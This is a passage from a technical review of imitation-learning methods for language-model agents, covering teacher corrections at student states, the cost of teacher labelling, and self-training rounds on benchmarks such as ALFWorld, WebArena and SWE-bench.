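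It is less clear that the student's states caused the gain. The teacher does all of the first round, and the student takes about 28% of the turns over the five rounds. Even when the student's share is largest, at 40%, its uninterrupted stretches average only 1.7 turns. In real use, a student acts alone for the whole task, and Lauffer and colleagues found that histories drift furthest from the teacher's after the student has acted alone for ten or more turns. The takeover version, which leaves the student alone for long stretches, gained less.

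The supervised baseline also trained on only 684 successful trajectories from a single pass over the tasks, while the correction methods drew on up to 2,560 attempts and kept many that failed. The turn-level student may have benefited from more varied teacher labels as well as from states it reached itself. Li and colleagues do not report a run with the teacher's share fixed at 100% in all five rounds, which would separate these explanations.

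### A teacher that can see the answer

Correcting a student's mistake is often harder than doing the task from the start. In ALFWorld, a student told to heat a mug may have put the wrong object in the microwave. The teacher has to notice the mistake, take the object out and still find the mug. Choudhury and Sodhi's method, LEAP, gives the teacher information that the student will never have. In ALFWorld, the teacher gets the location of each object and the best sequence of actions; in WebShop, the name and attributes of the right product; and in a set of command-line coding tasks, the correct code and its tests.

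The student first learns from ordinary demonstrations. In each round it attempts the training tasks, and the teacher, GPT-4o, reads the failed attempts alongside information hidden from the student and rewrites the reasoning and action at the steps that need it. The prompt tells the teacher not to reveal the hidden information. If the mug is in cabinet 4, a good correction sends the student to look in the likely places. Sending it straight to cabinet 4 would be a bad correction, because the student could copy that only by memorising or guessing.

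The amount of hidden information the teacher uses in its corrections strongly affects how well the student learns. On ALFWorld, the student solved 73.1% of tasks when the teacher used very little of it, 91% when the teacher used a moderate amount, and 5.2% when the teacher used it freely. Choudhury and Sodhi's guarantee for LEAP accordingly subtracts a term for how far the best possible student falls short of copying the teacher.

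Their student was Llama 3 8B, which solved 0.7% of the unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks before any fine-tuning:

| | Demonstrations only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar tasks | 65.7% | 91.0% | 83.6% | 91.8% |
| Tasks like those in training | 68.6% | 96.4% | 90.0% | 94.2% |

GPT-4o without the hidden information solved 65.7% of the unfamiliar tasks, so the corrections took the student well past its teacher's normal ability. Almost all of the improvement came in the first round. The second round made the student worse on both sets, with the largest losses on tasks that involve heating an object or examining one under a lamp. The third round only recovered what the second had lost. LEAP keeps whichever round's student does best on a validation set, which is a sensible precaution for any method of this kind.

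The student also outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, on WebShop, where it rose from 29.4% to 61.8% against GPT-4o's 58.4%, and narrowly on the command-line tasks (71.8% against 71.3%). When Llama 3 8B served as its own teacher, with access to the hidden information, its ALFWorld score rose from 65.7% to 82.1%, and eventually to 91.8%. Much of the teacher's value here evidently comes from its access to that information.

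### Correcting only the first mistake

*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCoRe, a method that changes the student's attempt as little as possible. The student finishes the task, and the teacher then reads the whole attempt. If the answer is wrong, the teacher replaces only the earliest mistaken step, and the student resumes from there. If the student goes wrong again, the teacher corrects the new mistake, up to five times. An attempt that ends in the right answer becomes training data, and reaching that answer is indirect evidence that the corrections were sound.

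This addresses Lauffer's first complaint about DAgger, since every correction belongs to a complete attempt that the developer can check. The teacher also judges each step knowing how the attempt turned out, whereas in DAgger it must choose an action without knowing the outcome. In the date-parsing example, the teacher would replace the decision to open `forms.py` and let the student choose the remaining steps itself.

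Because the student writes most of the text, the data stay close to what it can already do. SCoRe trains on the whole corrected trajectory, which seems to conflict with Lauffer and colleagues' finding that training on the student's own turns eliminated the gain. The difference may be that SCoRe removes the mistaken steps before training, while a late handover leaves them all in place. But a teacher that looks only for the step that led to the wrong answer will probably leave in many harmless, unproductive steps.

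The drawback is that this approach depends on the teacher's diagnosis. A long attempt can go wrong gradually, and the teacher may blame a late, obvious error when an earlier choice had already made success impossible. If an attempt still fails after five corrections, Lyu and colleagues leave it out of the supervised data. They later use some of these hard tasks for reinforcement learning, which starts from the steps just before a known mistake and rewards the student for matching the teacher's correction, or at least avoiding the original error, even when the final answer is wrong.

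On 12 benchmarks, the complete method brought a 7-billion-parameter student level with its 72-billion-parameter teacher and well ahead of behaviour cloning. That result includes the reinforcement learning stage, so it does not isolate the effect of the corrections. Lyu and colleagues also say that DAgger is not directly applicable to language-model agents that use many tools, but Li and colleagues' later results suggest that this was too pessimistic.

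### One round or several

Lauffer et al. and Lyu et al. each collected teacher corrections for only one version of the student. Their results show that teacher actions in the student's states can be valuable, but not whether repeating the process helps. Li et al. repeated it, as did Choudhury and Sodhi. Performance improved steadily in one case and levelled off unevenly in the other.

Alakuijala and colleagues give the clearest example of later rounds helping a language-model agent. Their teacher is the student model, Llama 3.1 70B, with human-written hints added to its prompt. In the first round, the hints describe the tools and good practice for each kind of task. The student trains to match the teacher's token probabilities, while its own prompt mostly lacks the hints.

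From the second round on, the trained agent attempts the training tasks without hints, and people look for patterns in its failures, such as forgetting to remove duplicates from a list. They describe each pattern to a language model, which finds the steps where the pattern occurs. At those steps, a short corrective hint at the end of the prompt produces a better action, and the agent trains on these actions.

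| Success on test tasks | All hints in the prompt, no training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolQA (questions that need databases and other tools) | 88.4% | 91.8% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| ToolQA, types of question absent from training | 74.7% | 79.7% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| OfficeBench (tasks in email, calendar and other office software) | 81.3% | 82.8% | 87.3% | 90.3% |

The second round used only 99 distinct states for ToolQA and 66 for OfficeBench, and the third used 68 and 30, with several sampled actions for each state. People wrote 36 corrective hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench. The agent did not obviously forget what it had learned in earlier rounds, although each adapter trained only on its own round's data. But three rounds is a short test of forgetting, and the later adapters each corrected only a few dozen states.

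The third round added 2.2 points on familiar types of ToolQA question and 0.6 on unfamiliar types, so its corrections may have been more specific to the training tasks. The paper's researchers wrote the hints themselves, and they could read failures closely and knew what a good hint looked like. Each round might help less with a less careful reviewer or in a domain where mistakes do not fall into a few patterns.

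| Work | Rounds with states from the student's own attempts | Training data in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Lauffer and colleagues | 1 | Corrections and ordinary teacher trajectories |
| Lyu and colleagues | 1, then reinforcement learning | Corrected attempts |
| Li and colleagues | 4, after one with the teacher alone | That round's attempts |
| Choudhury and Sodhi | 3 | All the data so far |
| Alakuijala and colleagues | 2, after one with hints throughout | That round's corrected steps |

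### Human takeovers on robots

Robot learning has used repeated corrections for longer, usually with a person as the teacher. *ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In each round, the robot attempts a task while a person watches. If it makes a recoverable mistake, the person takes control remotely and finishes the job. If a phone is about to fall, the person stops the attempt. A round ends after about 50 successful attempts, or 100 for the hardest task, assembling the contents of a phone box.

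On that task, human control fell from 81.2% of the recorded frames to 6.0% over the rounds, while the robot's success rate rose from 10% to 95%. This is encouraging, but the method uses reinforcement learning rather than DAgger. A second network estimates how good each recorded movement was, and the better ones get more weight in training. The share of frames under human control also depends on how soon the person chooses to step in.

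Yang and colleagues ran a DAgger baseline too. It imitates the successful data, including human corrections, without any estimate of how good each movement was. Its success rates by round were:

| Task | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone into a case | 5% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 55% | 43% |
| Sorting products | 5% | 5% | 15% | 80% | | |
| Assembling a phone box | 10% | 20% | 40% | 55% | | |

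The first round of corrections can be a poor guide to how well the method works. In the phone-packing row, the first two rounds left the robot's success rate at 5%, and the next two raised it to 55%. But in LEAP, one round was enough. The packing task leaves only millimetres of clearance, so the robot may have needed many corrections before its success rate rose.

In the last round, the rate fell from 55.0% to 43.3%. With 60 test attempts, the standard error of the final figure is about 6 points, so some or all of that drop could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues' own method kept improving on the same task and reached 80% in the fifth round.

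### When corrections made things worse than ordinary training

Andreychuk and colleagues report the clearest failure, in a setting without language models. The task is to move many robots across a grid without collisions. A small network controls each robot using only the 11-by-11 patch of cells around it. The teacher is a planning program that uses the whole grid to plan routes for all the robots. The network had already learned from a billion of the planner's moves.

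Andreychuk and colleagues continued the model's training in three ways: with more of the original data, with DAgger, and with their own method. DAgger did worse than training longer on the original data. They suspect that its single-step labels are the cause. Robots that have blocked each other need a whole sequence of correct moves to get free, and DAgger records only the first.

Their own method finds the point in an attempt where the robots' remaining routes got longest, has the planner solve the problem from there, and stores the next 32 steps of the solution. A network of 2 million parameters trained this way matched or beat an earlier one of 85 million on the test maps. Software repair has a similar problem. In the date-parsing example, the student cannot learn from the label "open `dates.py`" how to undo the bad edit, fix the parser and test it again. The teacher has to keep acting,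 or the student has to reach those later states in another attempt. Handing the whole task over to the teacher avoids this, which is an argument for takeovers even though Li and colleagues found turn-level mixing better.

The test was not entirely fair to DAgger, however. To collect the same number of examples, DAgger needed 12,800 planner runs per round, while the other method needed roughly 400 detailed solutions. To keep the computation manageable, Andreychuk and colleagues limited each DAgger run to 2 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for each detailed solution, so DAgger's labels were probably worse. The planner could also see the whole grid, which may have hurt DAgger further, since a robot cannot learn to make way for another that it cannot see.

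## How much teacher labelling a round needs

The correction methods described so far need very different amounts of teacher work. Lauffer and colleagues let the teacher finish the task, Lyu and colleagues have it replace one step at a time, and DAgger requires an action from it on every turn. Developers usually pay for each token a large teacher reads and writes, so they have to decide how to divide their budget. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares spending it on more full demonstrations, longer continuations from the student's states, or short continuations from more of those states.

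### What the developer controls

Ye and colleagues collect a round like this:

1. They train a first student by BC on teacher demonstrations and then freeze it.
2. The frozen student attempts each training task a fixed number of times, for example three times per HotpotQA question.
3. They pick one turn of each attempt and restore the environment to its state just before that turn.
4. The teacher continues from there.
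5. They train a new student, starting again from the base model, on the original demonstrations and the continuations together. The loss covers only the teacher's turns.

The developer can change when the teacher takes over, how many turns it continues, which student attempts it sees and which continuations go into training. The main recipes differ in the last three:

| Recipe | Student attempts sent to the teacher | Teacher's turns | Continuations kept |
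|---|---|---|---|
| Pure BC | None; the teacher starts the task itself | Whole task | All |
| Short continuations | All | At most a few | All |
| Full continuations | All | To the end of the task | All |
| Success filter | All | To the end | Those that solve the task |
| Failures only | Those that failed | To the end | Those that solve the task |

The way the takeover turn is chosen affects how much of the data comes from long attempts. Ye and colleagues wait until the student has finished and then choose among its turns with equal probability, so every attempt supplies the same number of starting points. Lauffer and colleagues draw the turn from a fixed range beforehand and discard the attempt if the student finishes first. Every turn is then equally likely to be chosen, so long attempts supply most of the data. If half the tasks take the student 2 turns and half take it 100, the long ones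 supply 98% of the starting points. The longest attempts are also those in which the student ran out of turns, often because it was stuck. If long tasks deserve extra labels, a developer can deliberately attempt them more often.

Waiting for the student to finish wastes some of its work, because the environment then has to go back to an earlier state. Ye and colleagues describe a cheaper procedure that gives the same result. They draw a tentative turn from 1 to a limit $T_0$ and let the teacher take over live if the student is still running at that turn. Otherwise they draw again from the $T$ turns that the student took. The chance of picking any particular turn is

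$$\frac{1}{T_0} + \frac{T_0 - T}{T_0}\cdot\frac{1}{T} = \frac{1}{T}$$

This doesn't work for the failures-only recipe, which needs to know how the attempt ended.

### Two costs

Ye and colleagues measure two costs of a round. Inference cost is the price of everything the teacher generates, including continuations the developer later discards. Training cost is the number of teacher tokens kept in the training set, which the student processes in every epoch. A university group with its own graphics processors may care only about what it pays to call the teacher, while a company that runs its own teacher may care more about training time.

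Let $A$ be 1 if a student attempt reaches the teacher and 0 otherwise, $k$ the number of turns the teacher then takes, $F$ 1 if the continuation passes the filter, and $K_{\text{tr}}$ the most turns the developer retains from each continuation. For each student attempt, the expected numbers of teacher turns are

$$\text{generated: } \mathbb{E}[A\,k] \qquad\qquad \text{retained: } \mathbb{E}[A\,F\min(k, K_{\text{tr}})]$$

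Rejecting an attempt before it reaches the teacher reduces both teacher labelling and training. Rejecting a continuation after the teacher has written it, or keeping only its first few turns, reduces only the amount of training.

Teacher labelling is sometimes the smallest cost. In one HotpotQA run, 3,000 one-turn continuations from a 235-billion-parameter teacher cost $0.67. The student's attempts and the final fine-tuning took about 20 minutes on an eight-GPU machine, or about $6.50 at the $20 an hour that Ye and colleagues assume. But HotpotQA attempts are short. A software-repair agent builds up a long history, and the teacher must read all of it before writing its first label.

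### A worked example

Suppose the teacher's provider charges $1 per million tokens for new input, $0.10 for cached input (text it has already processed) and $5 for output. The student's history has 20,000 tokens, each teacher turn has 500 output tokens, and each observation adds 1,000. With history $H$, output $a$, observation $o$ and prices $p_{\text{new}}$, $p_{\text{cache}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$, a continuation of $K$ turns costs

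$$C(K) = p_{\text{new}}\big[H + (K-1)(a+o)\big] + p_{\text{cache}}\Big[(K-1)H + \tfrac{(K-1)(K-2)}{2}(a+o)\Big] + p_{\text{out}}\,K a$$

This assumes that the teacher's own previous turn counts as new input when the teacher first reads it back.

Labelling one turn costs $0.0225, of which $0.0200 is for reading the history and $0.0025 is for writing the action. Each later turn adds only about $0.006, because most of its input is cached. Labelling three turns therefore costs about $0.0347, or about 1.5 times as much as labelling one turn. Without caching, it would cost $0.072, or 3.2 times as much as labelling one turn.

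The next table compares ways to spend $11, assuming a full attempt has a 2,000-token prompt and 20 turns. The 20,000-token history therefore ends after turn 12.

| Purchase | Price each | Price per teacher turn | Teacher turns for $11 | Student states covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-turn continuation | $0.0225 | $0.0225 | 490 | 490 |
| Three-turn continuation | $0.0347 | $0.0116 | 950 | 320 |
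| Continuation to the end (8 turns) | $0.0677 | $0.0085 | 1,300 | 160 |
| Full demonstration (20 turns) | $0.1100 | $0.0055 | 2,000 | 0 |

Full demonstrations are the cheapest source of labels. A three-turn continuation is worth buying only if each of its labels improves the student at least twice as much as a demonstration's label does, and a one-turn continuation only if its label does so four times as much. Keeping only successful continuations raises the price further. If the teacher solved 62.3% of the tasks it took over, as Claude did for Lauffer and colleagues, each successful continuation to the end would cost about $0.109, the price of a full demonstration, for fewer than half as many turns.

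### Gains over behaviour cloning

Ye and colleagues tested the recipes on three kinds of task:

| | HotpotQA | ALFWorld | OpenThoughts-TB-Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a question with at most four searches | Household tasks in text | Command-line tasks |
| Student | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
| Teacher | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B, after reinforcement learning | GLM-4.6 |
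| Test set | About 7,400 questions | 134 tasks | 70 tasks, three attempts each |
| Gain over the best BC student | +0.50 points | +1.12 points | +5.43 points |

The HotpotQA gain is about 37 questions, and the 20.4% lower teacher cost is the more useful result. The ALFWorld gain of 1.12 points is one or two tasks, and its confidence interval includes zero. Only the command-line student improved by much, and its data cost 82.7% less than the best BC student's.

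The pattern of scores on OpenThoughts-TB-Dev is more convincing than that single gap. BC students trained on 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a corpus of 15,209 teacher trajectories scored 11.4%, 10.2%, 11.1%, 13.6% and 13.2%, so ten times as much data added less than two points. A student trained on 5% of the corpus and an equal number of three-turn continuations scored 19.1%. If the 210 attempts behind each score were independent, the standard error of the difference between two students would be about 3.6 points, so a single comparison could be partly luck. But four of the five students trained on continuations of at least three teacher turns, with or without demonstrations, scored above 15%, and no BC student reached 14%.

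The BC baselines were also unusually well tuned on HotpotQA. Ye and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every epoch and chose among them by running each on 3,000 separate questions. Held-out loss was again a poor guide. Choosing by it would have lowered the BC students' scores by 2.1 to 6.7 points, several times the real gain from continuations. A comparison with a BC checkpoint chosen by loss could therefore easily make that gain look much larger than it is.

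### How far the teacher should continue

On the command-line tasks, a single teacher turn was too little:

| Training data (share of the corpus size) | Teacher turns per continuation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% demonstrations, 5% continuations | 1 | 11.3% |
| 5% demonstrations, 5% continuations | At most 3 | 19.1% |
| 2% demonstrations, 2% continuations | At most 3 | 16.1% |
| 2% demonstrations, 2% continuations | To the end | 18.0% |
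| 10% continuations only | At most 3 | 14.7% |
| 10% continuations only | To the end | 16.7% |

One of the collected trajectories suggests why. The task is to save a list of file names without the "./" that some commands put in front of them. The student's plan mentions this requirement, but its command leaves the "./" in. The teacher takes over on turn 4, notices the mistake in the output and reruns the listing with the right option. It then checks the file and confirms that the task is complete. A one-turn continuation would include the new command but not the check. The teacher's own demonstration of this task uses the right command from the start, so a BC student never sees how to fix the file.

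Having the teacher continue to the end scored about two points higher than stopping after three turns, with or without demonstrations in the training data. Both gaps are within the noise, and full continuations require more teacher labelling.

Length has almost no effect on HotpotQA scores. The table gives each recipe's best score on the 3,000 questions used to choose checkpoints. Each score has a 95% interval of about 1.8 points either way, and is slightly too high because it is the best of 15 checkpoints.

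| Teacher turns trained on, at most | Short continuations, no filter | Success filter | Failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 54.1% | 54.4% | 54.3% |
| 3 | 54.3% | 54.2% | 53.4% |
| 5 | 54.5% | 54.2% | 53.6% |

The best BC student, with four demonstrations per question, reached 53.9%. The conference version of *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* argued more strongly that covering more student states can beat longer or more heavily filtered continuations. In its experiments, three-turn continuations beat five-turn ones on HotpotQA. On ALFWorld, with a different small student, five turns beat continuing to the end for each of three training set sizes. The later HotpotQA scores don't reproduce the advantage of three turns, so the main argument for short continuations there is their lower cost.

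### Why late teacher turns can be poor targets

Only the first turn of a continuation starts from a state that the student produced. Each later turn starts from a state that follows one or more good actions by the teacher. If the developer keeps $\bar m$ teacher turns per continuation on average, a share $1/\bar m$ of the training states come from the student, which is all of them with one turn and an eighth with eight.

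A weak student may rarely reach the later states in a teacher's continuation. If it matched each of the teacher's corrective actions 60% of the time, it would reach the state before the third teacher turn in 36% of attempts and the state before the eighth in about 3%. Training on the eighth turn is then much like ordinary BC, but each label costs more. Turns from one continuation also share a task and a history, so they add less variety than the same number of turns from different tasks.

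Tasks that run long can make bad training examples. Ye and colleagues suggest that HotpotQA attempts that use all five permitted turns may involve badly posed questions. The last target would then be whatever answer the teacher gave when it ran out of searches.

Late turns can still be useful, because some recoveries take several steps, as they did for the robots in Andreychuk and colleagues' grid. The right length depends on how many turns a typical recovery takes and how often the student would manage the first few alone.

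### Filtering for success and for failure

The success filter didn't improve the HotpotQA students, although it required the teacher to finish every task. It can still suit a developer with little training time, because it leaves fewer continuations to train on. But, as with filtered demonstrations, it removes most of the hardest situations from the data.

The command-line training tasks had no tests to filter with, so Ye and colleagues had to keep every continuation, and continuations helped most there. Lauffer and colleagues, however, found that removing repetitive trajectories raised their students' scores by several points. A simple filter for obvious loops therefore seems sensible even for a developer who doesn't check outcomes.

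Sending the teacher only the student's failures gave the lowest score in three of the four HotpotQA rows. The tasks a student fails are often hard for the teacher too, and this recipe also discards the teacher's failures. In the earlier ALFWorld experiments, with 64 training tasks, no continuation passed both filters. The recipe always applies both filters, so the results don't show the effect of selecting failed attempts but keeping every continuation.

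Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When and What to Teach*, measured this waste. A 3-billion-parameter web agent worked through a fixed sequence of tasks, and whenever it failed one, GPT-4o attempted the same task from the beginning. The student then trained on GPT-4o's successful attempts, each paired with its own failed attempt. On MiniWoB, a set of small web tasks, about 87 teacher calls produced only about 45 usable demonstrations.

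Their remedy is to predict whether the teacher will succeed before calling it. For each new failure they find the most similar earlier ones and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the teacher solved earlier task $i$, and $w_i$ is larger for more similar tasks. They skip the call if $\hat p$ is below a threshold, unless there are too few similar tasks to judge by. Together with a rule that trains on only the most informative turns, this reduced teacher calls by 22.6% on average across two sets of web tasks. Success stayed about the same overall, although the two MiniWoB comparisons moved in opposite directions. With one training objective the student solved 40.5 of 125 tasks instead of 37.5, and with the other it solved 40.5 instead of 44.5.

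This filter saves money because it runs before the teacher generates anything. Like the success filter, though, it is biased towards tasks the teacher already handles.

### What one round leaves open

Ye and colleagues collected continuations once, from a frozen student. A second round might need continuations of a different length or a different mix of data. Further labels could also help less once the student has learned the most common recoveries.

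Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States*, tested OLIVE, a method that keeps collecting data as the student changes. In each training step, the current student acts for 5 or 10 turns, the teacher continues for up to 5, and the student trains on all the teacher's turns. On the school-science tasks of ScienceWorld, with GPT-5.4-mini as the teacher, they compared OLIVE with training on one full teacher attempt per task. The fixed data gave better results for the first two epochs and then stopped helping, while OLIVE kept improving and finished 13% ahead after five epochs. Over those epochs, the teacher wrote at most 25 turns per task for OLIVE, against at most 30 for a full attempt, so the two methods used similar amounts of teacher output. However, OLIVE's teacher had to read a new student history each time. The methods also differ in both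 their starting states and how often those states are refreshed, so the comparison doesn't show how much refreshing alone helped.

There is still no way to choose the continuation length without trying several, and no rule for how many demonstrations to keep in the mix. In the earlier ALFWorld experiments, the best share of student-state data was about 90%, 50% and 90% at three increasing budgets, which looks more like noise than a trend. Testing each setting means collecting data, training a student and running it on whole tasks, which can easily cost more than the teacher calls it saves. In reinforcement learning, *VH-GPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible stopping rule, which is to hand control back at the earliest tested state from which fresh student attempts succeed.

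## Further rounds without a stronger teacher

The correction methods in the last two sections all need a policy that acts better than the student. Sometimes none exists because the student is already the best model for the job, and sometimes the developer can't afford one or isn't allowed to train on its output. The student can still supply its own training data in rounds by attempting the tasks, retraining on the attempts that pass a check, and trying again. The check, which may be a test suite, a success signal from the environment, or a language model that judges the attempt, is then the only source of information about which actions were good.

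Several methods share this loop. Expert iteration, which grew out of work on board games around 2017, adds a search that finds better moves than the current network picks unaided. The network learns to imitate those moves, which in turn makes the search stronger. STaR (2022) applies the loop to reasoning problems and keeps the reasoning that leads to a correct answer. When the model fails a problem, STaR shows it the answer and has it write reasoning that leads there, so some hard problems still enter the data. ReST (2023) samples one large batch, trains on it several times with a rising quality threshold, and only then samples again. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the loop without any of these additions.

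### Why a second round can reach new tasks

An agent usually solves more tasks in many attempts than in one. Pan and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student resolved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified on its first attempt and 42.8% at least once in 16 attempts. Training on the successful attempts can make the agent usually solve tasks that it had solved only occasionally. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the agent's own filtered attempts narrow the gap between one attempt and the best of many, while trajectories from other sources raise the upper limit.

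The upper limit can also rise without outside help, because tasks share skills. Suppose a hard bug requires the agent to reproduce the fault, find the right file and handle an edge case, and the base policy does each of these 20% of the time. It fixes the bug in 0.8% of attempts, so eight attempts have a 6% chance of producing at least one success. Easier bugs need only one of the three skills and yield successes more often. If training on those successes raises the success rate on each skill to 50%, the agent fixes the hard bug in 12.5% of attempts, and eight attempts in the second round have a 66% chance of producing at least one success.

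The argument fails for a skill that the agent never shows on any task, since there is no success to learn it from.

### What repetition does with a weak check

Sort the attempts into kinds, and let $c_i$ be the chance that an attempt of kind $i$ passes the check. If the student copies the kept attempts perfectly, each round multiplies the share of each kind by $c_i$ and rescales, which is Russo's formula from the first section applied to whole attempts. After $r$ rounds the share is

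$$\pi_r(i) = \frac{\pi_0(i)\,c_i^{\,r}}{\sum_j \pi_0(j)\,c_j^{\,r}}$$

Suppose 20% of a base policy's attempts are correct, 10% are wrong but plausible, and 70% are obvious failures. The check passes all the plausible wrong attempts, 80% of the correct ones, and 5% of the obvious failures. It might reject some correct attempts because careful work runs into a time limit, for example.

| Round | Correct | Wrong but plausible | Obvious failure | Attempts that pass the check |
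|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 20% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 34% | 12% | 78% |
| 2 | 56% | 44% | 1% | 88% |
| 3 | 51% | 49% | 0% | 90% |
| 4 | 45% | 55% | 0% | 91% |

The first round helps a lot because it removes obvious failures, which the check detects well. After that, the only thing left to select on is the check's bias towards plausible but wrong work. True success peaks in round 2 and then falls, while the pass rate keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the check would see no reason to stop.

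### Two rounds on WebArena

Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve at Web Agent Tasks*, ran two rounds with a very weak check. Their agent, Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat, attempted each of WebArena's 812 tasks once. They discarded an attempt if the agent called the task impossible, answered "N/A" or gave no answer, or if the environment reported an error. They did not check attempts against the correct answers.

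The filter left 58 attempts, of which 25 (43%) were correct. Before filtering, the agent had solved 58 of the 812 tasks (7%), so the filter made the data six times as accurate but removed 33 of the 58 correct attempts. Many of those were probably on tasks where giving up is the right answer, since an agent that immediately answers "N/A" to every task passes 38 WebArena tasks.

Patel and colleagues then trained the agent on single steps from the kept attempts. This gave at most 232 examples, assuming four per attempt. They scored the agent on task completion and on capability, defined as the share of 136 groups of similar tasks in which it solved at least one non-trivial task.

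| Agent | Tasks completed | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 58 (7.14%) | 15.44 |
| After one round | 72 (8.87%) | 19.12 |
| After two rounds | 68 (8.37%) | 16.91 |

In the second round, they filtered the improved agent's attempts and used the base policy's attempt at a task whenever the filter rejected the new one. This gave them more training examples, but a higher proportion came from failed attempts, probably because the filter relied on the agent admitting failure. The first round had trained the agent only on attempts without such an admission, so it would probably admit failure less often afterwards, even when it had failed.

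The scores are weak evidence. At these success rates the standard error of each count is about 8 tasks, so chance could explain the loss of 4 and perhaps even the gain of 14. The agent also trained on the same 812 tasks used to score it, and its training data included 25 correct solutions to them, so the experiment can't show whether it improved on new tasks. The experiment also dates from when GPT-4 solved only about 14% of WebArena.

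Patel and colleagues also had the model invent new tasks on other websites, with imaginary web pages and solutions. An agent trained only on this invented data solved 50 tasks, fewer than the base policy, and took about 3.9 times as many invalid actions as the agent trained on the model's real attempts. Training on both kinds of data gave the study's best result, 76 solved tasks. The invented actions were never executed in a real environment, so those that would have failed stayed in the training data.

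### Coding agents trained on their own successes

Unit tests are a far better check than an agent's own reports of failure, but they did not make the loop reliable. Pan and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter student, trained on 491 teacher trajectories, attempt each SWE-Gym task six times, and roughly 6% of the attempts (868) succeeded. They then retrained the base model on the successes and the teacher trajectories together, and the score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% (46 tasks) to 8.7% (26 tasks).

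Lauffer and colleagues found much the same with a stricter filter, which removed repetitive attempts as well as failures. Their 32-billion-parameter student made three passes over 2,308 tasks, and training it on the remaining attempts severely lowered its SWE-bench Verified score. The same procedure barely changed the 7-billion-parameter student's score.

Size may not be the whole explanation. The 7-billion-parameter runs also included 1,000 of the original Claude trajectories to keep training stable, and no such addition is reported for the larger student's runs on its own attempts. But Pan and colleagues also mixed in teacher trajectories, and their 32-billion-parameter student still got worse.

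In Russo's analysis, a policy that perfectly imitates its own successes never gets worse, so the harm must come from the ways real training departs from that ideal. One possible cause is the quality of the successes, since both 32-billion-parameter students had learned from stronger models and their own passing attempts were probably clumsier than the teacher's. Some SWE-smith tasks are so easy that an agent can get stuck in a loop and still pass the tests. Before self-training, the student trained by Pan and colleagues repeated the same action three times in a row on 18.1% of SWE-bench Lite tasks, and they mention no filter for such attempts.

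The loop worked better in MoatlessTools, software that leads the model through fixed stages instead of letting it choose any command. The students started as ordinary open models, with no teacher trajectories. In each round, they made 30 attempts at each of 230 easier tasks.

| Student | Result on SWE-bench Lite | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Tasks resolved | 7.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
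| | Attempts with no edit | 56.3% | 29.0% | 23.3% |
| 32 billion parameters | Tasks resolved | 19.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| | Attempts with no edit | 24.3% | 18.3% | 9.7% |

The smaller student resolved nine more of the 300 tasks after two rounds, and the larger one resolved two more. Further rounds added almost nothing. The larger student nearly halved its empty submissions in round 2 without resolving any more tasks, so the loop seems to have taught it to submit edits more often but not to write better ones.

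The smaller student also had very few successes to learn from. Before training, it passed the tests in 172 of 6,900 attempts, on only 36 tasks. Training on all 172 successes gave a score of 9.3%, while limiting them to one, two or three per task gave 9.0%, 9.7% and 7.7%. These scores differ by no more than six tasks, so they don't support any particular limit.

The attempts that hurt the 32-billion-parameter agent were useful for training a verifier, a model that predicts whether an attempt solved its task. Pan and colleagues trained one on equal numbers of successes and failures, then used it to pick the best of eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. Trained on attempts from both the teachers and the student, the verifier raised the share of resolved tasks to about 27%. With teacher attempts alone, the share levelled off at around 22%. A developer who gets poor results from imitation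 may therefore still be able to use the same data to train a verifier.

### Reports that further rounds helped

*Beyond Policy Optimization* (Wang, Ji et al., 2025) describes a three-stage method for training agents with about 8 billion parameters. The first two stages train the agent on reasoning and tasks written by stronger models. In the last stage, the agent attempts tasks, and the attempts that the environment marks as successful are added to the training data from both earlier stages. This stage raised the average success rate across three benchmarks from 85.2% to 88.2%. The largest gain was on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, from 83.6% to 89.6%, or eight more tasks out of 134.

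Wang and colleagues ran the flywheel for only one round on ALFWorld and WebShop and two on ScienceWorld, where they don't report a score after the first round. They also don't report the effect of training for longer on the old data, so new successes may not account for the whole gain.

Zhou and colleagues at Alibaba trained MAI-UI, a family of agents that operate phones, in rounds. A language model judges each attempt. If the attempt failed, the judge finds the longest correct stretch from the start, which is added to the training data. Each round also adds new trajectories from human annotators and other agents. After all the supervised training, the 8-billion-parameter version solved 64.7% of AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in phone apps, compared with 47.6% for the model it started from. The main account gives neither the number of rounds nor a comparison without them, so we can't tell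 how much of the 17-point gain came from repeating the process.

*EE-MCP* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in choosing new tasks. Its agent controls desktop software through both the screen and direct tool calls. After each round, Claude judges the agent's attempts, and the system generates new tasks aimed at the agent's weaknesses and scripts to set up the software for them. Claude then demonstrates those tasks, and the agent is retrained from the base model on all the data so far, including some of its own successful attempts.

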